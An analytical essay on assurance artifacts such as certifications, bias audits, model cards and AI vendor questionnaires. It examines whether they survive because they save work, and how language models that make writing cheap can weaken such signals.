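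Plants in industries that generated more toxic waste, and so attracted more attention from regulators, were more likely to have management systems. But among plants that had a system, those in these industries were no more likely to certify it. King and colleagues suggest that regulators can see for themselves whether a system works and don't need the certificate. If that's right, a powerful party creates demand for an artifact only when it also finds direct checking difficult or expensive, which is close to the cost claim about assessors. But the cost claim also requires the supplier to save work, and the study gives no reason to think that car suppliers did.

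### Hospital accreditation, where the law creates the saving

A law can sustain an artifact without requiring it, as US hospital accreditation shows. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions. A hospital can qualify through a state agency's inspection or through accreditation by a government-approved private body, most often the Joint Commission. Accreditation has had this role since Congress created Medicare in 1965.

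Accreditation clearly saves the government work, since state inspectors don't routinely have to survey accredited hospitals. Whether it saves hospitals work is less clear. A hospital pays the accreditor, whereas a state survey for Medicare is free, so accreditation looks more expensive for the Medicare decision alone. Most hospitals choose it anyway, which may be partly because state licensing bodies and private insurers often accept the same accreditation. Reputation may matter too, though it isn't a saving in the narrow sense.

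*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compares 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 reviewed by state agencies, using the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients. Among patients admitted for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that didn't meet the study's threshold for significance. Death rates after surgery were the same, at 2.4%. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical patients, 22.4% against 23.2%, while patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-reviewed hospitals.

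Both groups of hospitals had passed some kind of inspection, so the study can't show what would happen without one, or that accreditation is useless. It does suggest that accreditation doesn't identify much better hospitals than the free inspection does. That may be fine for the government, which gets about the same result with less work.

Accreditation replaces a government inspection only because the law allows it, so the statute is consistent with both the cost claim and the legal explanation. If Congress withdrew legal recognition of accreditation, most hospitals would stop paying for it if the legal explanation is right, whereas under the cost claim they would continue if enough insurers and licensing bodies still accepted it in place of their own checks.

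### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a better test, because it required an artifact that hardly anyone had produced before. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on their website and notify applicants. The audit includes impact ratios, which compare how often the tool advances applicants from different groups. If it advances 30% of applicants in the group with the highest rate and 21% of those in another group, the second group's ratio is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

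In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, as a job seeker might. The students searched over about two weeks in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Outsiders can't tell whether this is mass disobedience, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same software and only one be covered. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which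 draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, reports that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

The published audits were mostly favorable. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were under 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

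Saving hours and fees doesn't explain what those clients did. They had already done the expensive part, and putting a PDF on a website takes a few minutes. They feared liability and wanted to avoid handing evidence to a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

Renewal is the closest thing to a direct measure of survival. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tracked the reports until November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 separate audits. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 (52%). That is probably a low estimate, because some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or posted the new audit somewhere obscure, but it is still a poor renewal rate for an audit the law requires every year.

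#### Did the audits save anyone work?

For employers the audit was mostly a new expense, since few had been answering this question before. It still adds work, though the expense has probably fallen. The law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same underlying results in reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted about tools from one vendor, HireVue. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the audit firm Eticas built to automate much of the process.

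The law's intended assessors were job applicants, who would read the results and decide where to apply. They hadn't been checking employers' software before, so the law saved them no work and gave them considerable new work. The students in Wright and colleagues' study clicked through an average of 19 pages in search of an audit report and often didn't find one. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports.

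Even a reader who found an audit report might not learn much about the employer that posted it. When the data was pooled, readers often couldn't tell how much came from that employer. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Unlike Wright's team, Gerchick and colleagues found many low ratios, with at least one under 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures are compatible because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, so the same set of documents can look clean or worrying depending on whether someone counts ratios or audits.

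So the artifact saved work for neither side, had the law behind it, and only partly survived. This fits the claim about saving work fairly well, but it also fits the legal explanation, because the mandate was weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found very few. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm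 that sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If many more audits appear over the next year or two while the work of producing one stays about the same, that would be good evidence that enforcement, rather than the work involved, decides how many employers publish.

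### Disclosures about clinical AI

A federal rule on health software, HTI-1, is similar but has a more expert audience. Since January 2025 it has required developers of certified health-record systems to show users 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supply. The list includes the model's intended use, the data behind it, how the developer tested it for fairness and how well it performed. People in the field call such a list a model card. As in New York, the rule set no minimum performance.

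In December 2025 the office in the US Department of Health and Human Services that wrote the rule proposed removing the model-card requirement. The proposal was part of HTI-5, a package the office presented as deregulation that would reduce the work of complying. The proposal didn't repeal the requirement, but did threaten it within a year of its taking effect.

Model cards were more likely than the hiring audits to save work for both sides, because every hospital using a model could read the same card instead of sending the developer its own questions. But many hospitals weren't evaluating their models locally, so a card saved them little work, and developers had a new document to write and keep current.

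The burden on developers that the government wants to remove is a gross figure, so the cards could still have saved developers work overall if they cut enough correspondence with customers. Removing the requirement would help show whether they did. Developers that were saving work would keep producing cards. If developers stopped as soon as they could, and hospitals didn't object, the law was probably the only reason the cards had survived.

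### The cases together, and the ones that are missing

| Case | Less work for the assessor? | Less work for the assessed party? | Legal mandate? | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001, plants with distant buyers | Probably | Unknown | No | Plants adopted it; renewal not measured |
| ISO 14001, car suppliers | Probably | Doubtful | No, but large customers gave preference | Same |
| US hospital accreditation | Yes | Doubtful for Medicare alone | Optional substitute for state inspection | Yes, since 1965 |
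| New York City bias audits | No | No | Yes, weakly enforced | Partly; successors found for 13 of 25 reports |
| US clinical-AI model cards | Possibly | Doubtful | Yes | Government proposed removal in December 2025 |
| EPA 33/50 programme | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | No | No; closed after meeting its goal |

The clearest survivor saved work for the assessor and also had legal backing. No row has a clear yes in both work columns, which is a problem for the strict version of the claim, though the "unknown" and "doubtful" entries are mostly there because nobody recorded the hours. The six cases were chosen because someone had studied them, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

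A bigger problem is that schemes that disappear tend to leave few records. Suppose that 100 assurance schemes start, 80 of them save work for both sides, and 20 of the 100 are still in use ten years later, including 16 that save work. Saving work made no difference to survival, because the share of schemes that save work is 80% both at the start and among the survivors. But a researcher who examines only the survivors would see that most of them save work and could conclude that this helped them last. To discover the mistake, the researcher would need to find the 64 schemes that also saved work but fell out of use.

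An artifact can also become easier to use because it has survived. An old one has had time to attract templates, consultants and software, like the tool that Eticas built for New York's audits. Someone who measures how much work it takes after twenty years may find that it takes little and wrongly conclude that this is why it lasted. The measurement has to come from the artifact's early years, before anyone knew whether it would catch on.

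Even recent records disappear. Some of the New York employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, overwriting it. Gerchick and colleagues began saving permanent copies, but still lost one report when it was removed from a website before they had checked their data against it. Researchers can study 33/50 because its participants already had to report their emissions to the government, which kept the figures. If a hospital wrote its own AI questionnaire, and three vendors filled it in but nobody used it again, there would be no such record.

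## When a cheap artifact stops telling good from bad

The ISO 14001 certificate spread among US factories even though certified plants polluted slightly more than their peers. An artifact can get worse at telling good vendors from bad ones while remaining popular, so that ability has to be measured separately from the number of certificates and the hours they save.

### What a pass is worth

The usual measure of discriminating power is the likelihood ratio:

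LR = P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

The ratio divides the share of good vendors that pass by the share of bad vendors that pass. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1, and a pass carries no information about whether a vendor is good.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 vendors are bad, and 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones pass. Then 760 good vendors and 80 bad ones pass. A good vendor is about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a bad one, which is the likelihood ratio. The probability that a passing vendor is bad is 80/840, or 9.5%, less than half the 20% a buyer would assume without the artifact.

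Now suppose that templates, consultants and language models make preparation so easy that 99% of good vendors and 95% of bad ones pass. Then 792 good vendors and 190 bad ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, and a vendor that passes has a 19.3% probability of being bad, barely below the starting 20%. Failing is still informative, since 10 of the 18 vendors that fail are bad, but very few fail.

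Pass rates alone can't reveal this kind of decline. If the overall pass rate rose from 84% to 90%, vendors might have improved, so that only 9% were now bad and 4% of those that passed were bad. But the rate could also reach 90% if the vendors were no better than before and the bad ones had learned to pass, so that 70% of them did. Then 15.6% of the vendors that passed would be bad. Buyers could tell these cases apart only if they knew from another source which vendors were bad, and they use the artifact because they lack that information.

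The extra false passes can easily outweigh the hours saved. In the invented example of 25 vendors and 40 buyers, a shared document saved an average of 23.5 hours per assessment. If the separate assessments had the stronger pass rates, the shared document had the weaker ones, and buyers approved every vendor that passed, they would approve a bad vendor in 19% of assessments with the shared document and 8% with separate ones. Leaving aside the few good vendors that no longer fail, sharing would do more harm than good if each bad approval used up more than about 214 hours of somebody's time (23.5 ÷ 0.11).

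### A signal doesn't have to be expensive

It is tempting to conclude that a cheap artifact must be uninformative. The theory of signalling, which goes back to Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, doesn't support this. In Spence's theory, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a qualification can still separate able applicants from the rest, even if it teaches them nothing, because it is harder for less able people to get. The necessary condition is a difference in cost:

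cost to the good type < reward for passing < cost to the bad type.

Suppose any vendor would spend up to 100 hours of work to pass. If a document takes every vendor 90 hours, good and bad vendors will both produce it, so it won't help tell them apart. Another document might take 2 hours for a vendor that already keeps test records and 150 hours for one that has to invent a consistent set. Only the first vendor will produce it, so the document is informative even though it takes honest vendors little work.

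In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a tribe whose members prove themselves by killing a lion. The test works as long as killing a lion is much easier for tough people than for everyone else, and it stops working once the tribe has guns and anyone can do it.

Whether a bad vendor fakes a document depends on the reward as well as the work involved. If a fake takes 150 hours and each buyer that accepts the document is worth 10 hours to the vendor, faking isn't worthwhile with ten buyers, because a pass is worth only 100 hours. With 40 buyers, a pass is worth 400 hours and faking becomes worthwhile. Reuse spreads the work of faking over many buyers, just as it spreads honest work, so an artifact that was reliable among a few buyers may become unreliable just because more buyers accept it.

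### When silence is informative

Signalling explains how buyers can learn about a vendor's quality from its actions when they can't check that quality directly. Sometimes, however, buyers can check a vendor's statement, for example by rerunning a test. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the theory for this case in 1981. It implies that buyers learn more when disclosure costs less.

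Suppose five vendors sell products that are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50% accurate. Each can prove its figure at no cost, and buyers pay in proportion to the accuracy they expect. If nobody discloses anything, buyers assume the average, 70%. The vendors at 90 and 80 do better by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent vendors to 60. The vendor at 70 then discloses, which lowers the average to 55, so the vendor at 60 does too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the worst vendor silent, so buyers can infer that its product is 50% accurate.

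If proof costs each vendor the equivalent of 12 points of accuracy, only the vendors at 90 and 80 disclose. The vendor at 70 would be left with 58 after paying for proof, which is less than the average of 60 that buyers already assume for the three silent vendors. Buyers therefore can't distinguish the products at 70, 60 and 50. Cheaper proof would reveal more about all three.

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the vendor has the figure and could prove it. So many of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets lack performance results that a buyer can't tell whether a vendor got a bad result, never measured performance or saw no reason to publish the figure. A missing bias audit in New York is just as ambiguous.

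### Cheap to produce or cheap to fake

People tend to confuse the cost to a good vendor of producing an artifact honestly with the cost to a bad vendor of producing one that looks just as good. Each kind of vendor will produce the artifact if its own cost is less than the reward. Lowering the honest cost therefore leads more good vendors to produce it, which raises the top of the likelihood ratio, while lowering the cost of faking raises the bottom by leading more bad vendors to do the same.

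In the example with 1,000 vendors, suppose preparation became easier only for honest vendors. Their pass rate would rise from 95% to 99%, while the bad vendors' rate stayed at 40%. The probability that a passing vendor was bad would then fall slightly, from 9.5% to 9.2%. All the damage in the earlier calculation therefore came from making preparation easier for bad vendors.

The table gives rough judgements about four kinds of artifact, assuming that a language model is available to everyone.

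| Artifact | Cost to produce honestly | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
| A free-text answer such as "high accuracy" | Low | Low |
| A score on unpublished test cases that the buyer can rerun | Low, once the test exists | High |
| A long written policy that nobody checks against practice | High if the company follows it | Low |
| Several months' trial at the buyer's own site | High | High |

Reducing the work an artifact takes is safest when the artifact resembles the second row. The third row is worse than it looks, because an honest company has to train people and change how it works, while a dishonest one only has to write the policy. A buyer who treats a long policy as evidence of effort could favour the dishonest company.

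### Who asks for the certificate

Who pays for a certificate can also affect how informative it is. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compared certification paid for by the seller with certification paid for by the buyer. Their model has one seller, one buyer and an honest certifier, and only the seller knows whether the product is good.

Suppose a good product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 70 to make, while a bad one is worth 10 and costs nothing. If half of sellers have good products, a buyer who can't tell which are good will pay 55, the average value. A good seller can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. If it can buy a certificate for less than 30, it can prove its quality, sell at 100 and still make a profit. A bad seller has no use for an honest certificate, so the buyer can infer that any product without one is bad.

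When the buyer pays for certification, the market is less transparent. A good seller asks a high price, and a bad seller sometimes asks the same price, hoping the buyer won't check. If buyers always checked, bad sellers would stop bluffing and checking would become pointless. So buyers check only some of the time, and some bad products get through. A profit-maximising certifier benefits from the buyer's uncertainty, so in the model it sets a fee that keeps the market as opaque as possible.

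Stahl and Strausz therefore describe certification bought by sellers as a signal and certification bought by buyers as an inspection. A vendor's SOC 2 report is a signal, and a hospital's own trial of a product is an inspection. In principle, customers can infer something about a vendor from its lack of a SOC 2 report, but not from a hospital's decision not to run a trial. However, a new company with two customers may have no report because it can't spread the expense, so the lack of one can reflect its size as much as its quality.

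The model also leaves out the most obvious objection to letting sellers pay, which is that a seller can look for a lenient certifier. Stahl and Strausz set aside bribery and manipulation because they depend on the details of each market, and they stress that including them could change their advice to prefer seller certification. They also find that buyer certification can be better for society when someone subsidises it, as governments and donors do for some consumer testing organisations. So the model is only a weak reason to trust the certificates that vendors supply, though it is a good reason to pay attention when one is missing.

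### What happened when writing became cheap

Freelancer.com, an online market for short-term work, offers unusually good data on a signal that suddenly became easy to fake. Employers post jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal, like a cover letter. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, the economist Anaïs Galdin says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. In April 2023 the site gave many paying members a button that wrote a proposal from the job description. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

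Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, collected 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals from 0 to 18, with extra credit for signs that the worker had read the job post. Proposals copied almost word for word from the worker's other applications got none of this extra credit. They also measured how long each worker took between opening the post and applying.

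Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half on a proposal, which was enough to separate those who had read the job post from those who hadn't. Proposals at the top of the scale won jobs at nearly four times the average rate, and among workers who were hired, those with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. This is strong evidence that a signal can be informative even when it takes little effort to produce.

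Language models removed most of the difference. Proposals written with the site's own tool had an average grade of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on them got slightly lower grades. By 2024 a better proposal helped a worker only as much as bidding $15 less, and it no longer predicted a five-star job. Grades were more spread out than before, and employers could still see that some proposals were better than others, but they could no longer learn much about the workers from the ranking. Large differences between vendors' answers therefore don't prove that a questionnaire works.

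Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar decline with a cruder measure, the overlap in keywords between a letter and the job post. Their data covered 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. After the tool appeared, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 51%, and the link with a job offer by 79%. Workers used the tool for only about 17% of the letters, but employers couldn't tell which ones, so they had reason to discount all of them, including those people had written themselves.

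The studies aren't independent, since they use the same website and overlapping periods. OpenAI also released GPT-4 a month before the site's tool, so it's hard to attribute the whole change to the tool. But it hardly matters which program people used when the question is whether easier writing weakens a signal.

#### Who lost

Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool improved the best writers' letters 27% less than the worst writers'. Employers responded partly by relying more on review scores. The link between these scores and callbacks rose by 5%, though there was no such change for job offers. Review scores are harder to fake than letters but favour people who already have a record on the site.

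To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, which hurt them when they had to compete mainly on price. Among the top fifth, those with the highest costs lost 24% of their jobs. Real proposals kept some of their influence, so the actual shift was probably smaller.

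Employers as a group were hardly affected, because lower wages roughly made up for less able workers. Something similar could happen with AI vendors. Careful testing raises a vendor's costs. If buyers can't tell which products were tested carefully, they will tend to choose the cheaper one, and may be content with it because they paid less. The careful vendor would then have a strong reason to want a better artifact, while many of its customers would not.

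Workers kept sending letters, and applications per job more than doubled, but the letters had much less effect on who got hired.

#### When the tools sharpen a signal

Language models don't have to make a signal worse. According to Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the effect depends on who gets the bigger boost. They describe the quality of a pitch as

*s* = *a* + *e*ₙ + *G*·*e*g + *ε*,

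where *a* is effort, *e*ₙ is the writer's expertise, *e*g is the boost the writer gets from AI, and *ε* is chance. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. What matters most is the covariance between *e*ₙ and *e*g, which is positive if experts tend to get the larger boost. If it is sufficiently positive, AI widens the gap between experts and novices and makes them easier to tell apart. If the boost is similar for everyone or slightly larger for novices, it makes them harder to tell apart. (A very large boost for novices alone could in theory make them easy to spot again, but the paper considers this unlikely.)

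To test this, Cowgill and colleagues asked 343 people to write job applications or start-up pitches in one field where they had experience and one where they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. They gave the results to 801 evaluators who had worked in hiring or investing and knew whether ChatGPT had been available. Over 6,440 evaluations, errors in judging who was an expert were 4 to 9% larger with ChatGPT. The effect is modest and clear only on some measures. The plain average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. But evaluators would pay about $2 more per pitch for a background check or market research when ChatGPT had been available, which suggests they trusted those pitches less.

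For writers from countries where English isn't the main language, the result was reversed. Experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and evaluators judged them somewhat more accurately when it was available, at least on one of the two accuracy measures. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts already knew the English terms in their field and could direct the tool better.

An assurance form could perhaps use the same effect. If vendors have to describe their commitment to safety, a language model helps a vendor with nothing to report at least as much as one with a good testing programme. If they have to provide the test data, the date, the number of cases and the error rate for each group, the model can help a good vendor organise its records, but can only invent them for a vendor that has none. The form would therefore still need some way of checking the records.

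### From cover letters to assurance

None of these experiments involved an assurance document, and the comparison is only partly valid. A cover letter on Freelancer.com mattered mainly as evidence of effort. A vendor's questionnaire is supposed to contain facts the buyer needs, such as where the vendor stores data, and those are just as useful if a language model typed them. Vendors can also face legal consequences for false statements in a contract, whereas few people would sue a freelancer over an insincere cover letter. Buyers of AI systems also usually have fewer candidates. The NHS imaging networks received four to nine tenders each, so a panel could question every bidder.

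The loss of polish as evidence does carry over to vendors' answers. Specific, well-organised answers used to suggest that someone competent had spent time on them. Buyers who still make that inference will probably overrate weak vendors. Employers seem to have made the same mistake with weak applicants during the first two months after the writing tool appeared, when it helped its users get more callbacks.

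Assessors of AI systems may also be slower than employers on Freelancer.com to notice that a document has become less informative. Those employers mostly bought small jobs that took hours or days, and bad work was soon obvious. A hospital could use a biased model for years without finding out, and some hospitals never check their models locally. When feedback is that slow, a document can lose most of its ability to distinguish good systems from bad before anyone stops relying on it.

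Some assessors may instead switch to evidence about a less important quality that is still easy to measure. Cowgill and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will lead employers to do this by blurring the signal for a more important quality. Government agencies that rely on security certificates when they get vague FactSheets may already be doing it.

### Four routes to a meaningless pass

Faking, teaching to the test, selective reporting and drift make artifacts worse at distinguishing good from bad. Only faking requires anyone to say or show something false, so checking whether each statement is true will miss the other three.

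Faking includes inventing results, copying audit reports, as has been alleged in the compliance industry, and altering products for the test. Stahl and Strausz report that Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer testing organisation, used to order products directly from manufacturers but began buying them in shops after it noticed that manufacturers were manipulating the samples. The change made faking much harder without adding any work for honest manufacturers. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to test the version customers use instead of one the vendor has prepared for the assessor. Even occasional spot checks may deter some vendors.

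Teaching to the test produces an accurate test score that no longer represents the wider ability. A vendor that knows the test cases can tune its product until it gets 91% of them right, even if it still gets only 70% of new ones right. Its test score will look almost identical to that of a competitor that gets 92% on the test and 90% on new cases. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Cowgill compares AI writing tools with tutoring for college entrance exams, which may have weakened those exams in a similar way. He also suggests that tests with a low ceiling are especially vulnerable, because strong candidates already score near the maximum and only weak ones have room to improve. AI researchers call this problem saturation. Assessors can look for teaching to the test by trying the system on new cases, but cases gradually stop being new to vendors once they are published or widely shared.

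In selective reporting, a vendor runs several tests and shows only the best result. Suppose a good system has an 80% chance of passing a test and a bad one has a 10% chance. If each vendor takes the test once, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 8. If vendors can take ten independent versions and report one pass, nearly all good systems pass, but so do 65% of bad ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. If 20% of systems are bad, the chance that a system with a reported pass is bad rises from 3% to 14%. Every reported result is genuine, and a buyer who reran the reported test might well get the same score. Cheaper testing makes the problem worse because vendors can afford more tests. Unravelling would solve it if buyers knew how many tests each vendor had run, since they could then ask for the missing results. The New York employers that paid for bias audits could decline to publish them largely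 because outsiders didn't know the audits existed.

Drift happens when, after an honest assessment, the vendor changes the model or the customer starts using it on different patients, so the old result no longer applies. In the original example, 9.5% of vendors that passed were bad. If every monthly update turns 1% of the good systems bad, then after a year 19.8% of the vendors holding a pass are bad, about the same as the share among all vendors at the time of the assessment. The pass still has some value, because the vendors without one have deteriorated too, but the likelihood ratio has dropped from 2.4 to 1.7. A buyer can ask which version the assessor examined and what has changed since. The report should give the version number, but the buyer usually has to rely on the vendor for the list of changes.

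## AI vendor questionnaires

Buyers who want to know which version of a model they are getting, or what has changed in it, usually ask in a questionnaire. RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020) surveyed people who check suppliers for a living, and 84% said their organisation used questionnaires, more than any other method. According to the report, nobody on either side enjoys the process, which makes the use of questionnaires hard to reconcile with the claim that assurance documents survive by saving work for both sides.

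### How a questionnaire works

A buyer usually starts by sorting vendors into risk tiers by how much harm each could do if its safeguards failed. The tier depends on what the buyer does with the product. ISACA's *Enhancing Third Party Risk Management* gives the example of a marketing analytics tool that stores anonymised data for one customer and regulated personal information for another. The second customer has many more questions to ask, even though the vendor and software are the same.

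The buyer then picks a questionnaire, with more questions for riskier vendors. The vendor's staff answer it and attach evidence such as policies and test results, or send a SOC 2 report in place of some answers. The buyer reads the reply, asks about gaps, and decides whether to accept the vendor, require fixes first, or reject it.

Many organisations skip some of these steps. ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) is an industry survey of 1,465 practitioners, run by the Ponemon Institute for a company that sells assessment software. On average, their organisations had 2,643 vendors and assessed 36% of them, and 27% of the vendors that received a questionnaire never replied. Only 16% of organisations said they typically completed at least 90% of the required fixes before using a vendor, and 18% completed none. Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*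 (2026), a summary of the same survey, implies that only about 28% of organisations match their questions to a vendor's risk.

### Four shared forms

The best-known general form is the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, which the industry group Shared Assessments revises every year and licenses to users. *SIG Questionnaire*, a guide from the software vendor Rescana, describes the full version as several hundred questions in about twenty areas, including one on AI since the 2025 edition. A shorter version is called SIG Lite. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook Updates* announced references to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists "mappings" to that standard and to the US government's AI risk framework. A mapping matches a question to a clause in another standard, so a vendor can reuse what it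 has already written for one to answer the other.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a list of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 areas. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) describes a matching questionnaire that covers each control and has a section where vendors justify their answers and provide evidence. Vendors can publish their answers in the alliance's STAR Registry, where any buyer can look them up. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), for example, is a self-assessment covering the AI features of an insurance software product. Self-assessment is the lowest level in the registry.

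Universities have their own form, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which EDUCAUSE describes as a way to see a company's security, privacy, accessibility and compliance in one place. EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025) presents the new AI questions in the form's latest major version. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives customers completed copies on demand. This is an example of the n-by-m saving, since Amazon answers once and each university only has to read the result.

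The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, the 23-question form for US public agencies, began for a different reason, which was that the agencies' main problem was getting vendors to answer at all. According to City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors had been reluctant to tell the city about privacy and data use, and other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and the coalition had more than 850 by August 2025, according to a GovAI Coalition presentation. A vendor finds it harder to refuse hundreds of customers than one.

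### One question in two forms

Many buyers of AI software want to know whether the vendor will train its model on their data. HECVAT's question AISC-02 asks whether user input influences the model. HECVAT Pro, an unofficial guide, warns that companies often answer "no" but forget about fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and feedback loops. Suppose a chatbot vendor doesn't train on ordinary conversations, but its engineers adjust the model using replies that users marked as bad. The person filling in the form could honestly believe the answer is "no".

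Vendors use the GovAI Coalition's template, *FactSheet for AI Systems*, to describe how they trained a system and what data they used. A vendor could do this fully and still leave a city unsure what will happen to its own records. In practice, few do it fully. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed sheets and gave 22 of them the lowest of three scores for training data. One vendor wrote that its models learned from "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any language model. Some vendors couldn't have said much more, because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what went into it.

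A better version would split the question into parts. GovRAMP, which runs a security programme for state and local governments, suggests asking whether the vendor uses the agency's data to "train, tune, or improve the model", whether the agency is opted out by default, and whether it can refuse training without losing the AI features. It also suggests asking how the agency can independently check the protections.

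A vendor's answer to HECVAT's question or the FactSheet's isn't conclusive without evidence, and the FactSheet's text box doesn't require any. The Cloud Security Alliance is stricter with buyers. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), it tells auditors to look for evidence that the customer reviewed the vendor's SOC 2 report or similar attestation, and for contracts that enforce rules on data handling. Even those documents don't show which records went into a training run unless an auditor tested for that.

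A false "no" may break the contract or data protection law, according to HECVAT Pro. But it costs the vendor nothing until someone finds out. Suppose the answer wins a contract worth $100,000 in profit and the customer has a 5% chance of discovering the truth. The expected penalty exceeds the profit only if discovery would cost the vendor more than $2 million ($100,000 ÷ 0.05). Few customers could recover that much over one misused dataset.

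### Hours, decisions and trust

Almost all figures on questionnaires come from companies that sell an alternative to them or software for handling them, so the figures warrant some suspicion.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) puts the work at 5 to 15 hours per questionnaire. The buyer's whole assessment takes longer. In ProcessUnity's survey, 63% of respondents said one assessment took their team more than 40 hours, and 28% said more than 160. In the older RiskRecon and Cyentia survey, the median organisation assessed 50 vendors a year for each full-time employee, which is about 36 hours per vendor if an employee works 1,800 hours a year and does nothing else.

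Some of the other numbers are hard to believe. CyberGRX, which runs a paid exchange for sharing assessments, announced in 2019 that the average vendor spent 15,000 hours a year filling in customers' questionnaires. At 5 to 15 hours each, that would be 1,000 to 3,000 a year, which might be right for a large cloud company but not for a typical vendor.

CyberGRX also reported that customers acted on only 8% of the assessments. This is the closest available figure for how often an assessment changes a decision, but it may not count a buyer who reads a good set of answers, cancels a planned site visit and signs the contract, even though that buyer relied on the questionnaire. Some action may also come too late to affect the purchase. Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management*, based on 112 respondents, found that only 49% of vendor-risk teams could block a new vendor and 28%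 could end an existing contract over security concerns. In about half of these organisations, then, the people who read the questionnaire can't stop the purchase on their own.

#### Where the 34% figure comes from

Articles about questionnaires often repeat that only 34% of risk professionals believe vendors' answers. The figure comes from RiskRecon and Cyentia's 2020 survey of 154 people, about two-thirds of whom worked in finance. Many took the survey at workshops hosted by RiskRecon, and others came from a professional association and a LinkedIn group. RiskRecon sells security ratings, which it calculates from outside a company without asking the company anything, so it benefits when buyers distrust questionnaires.

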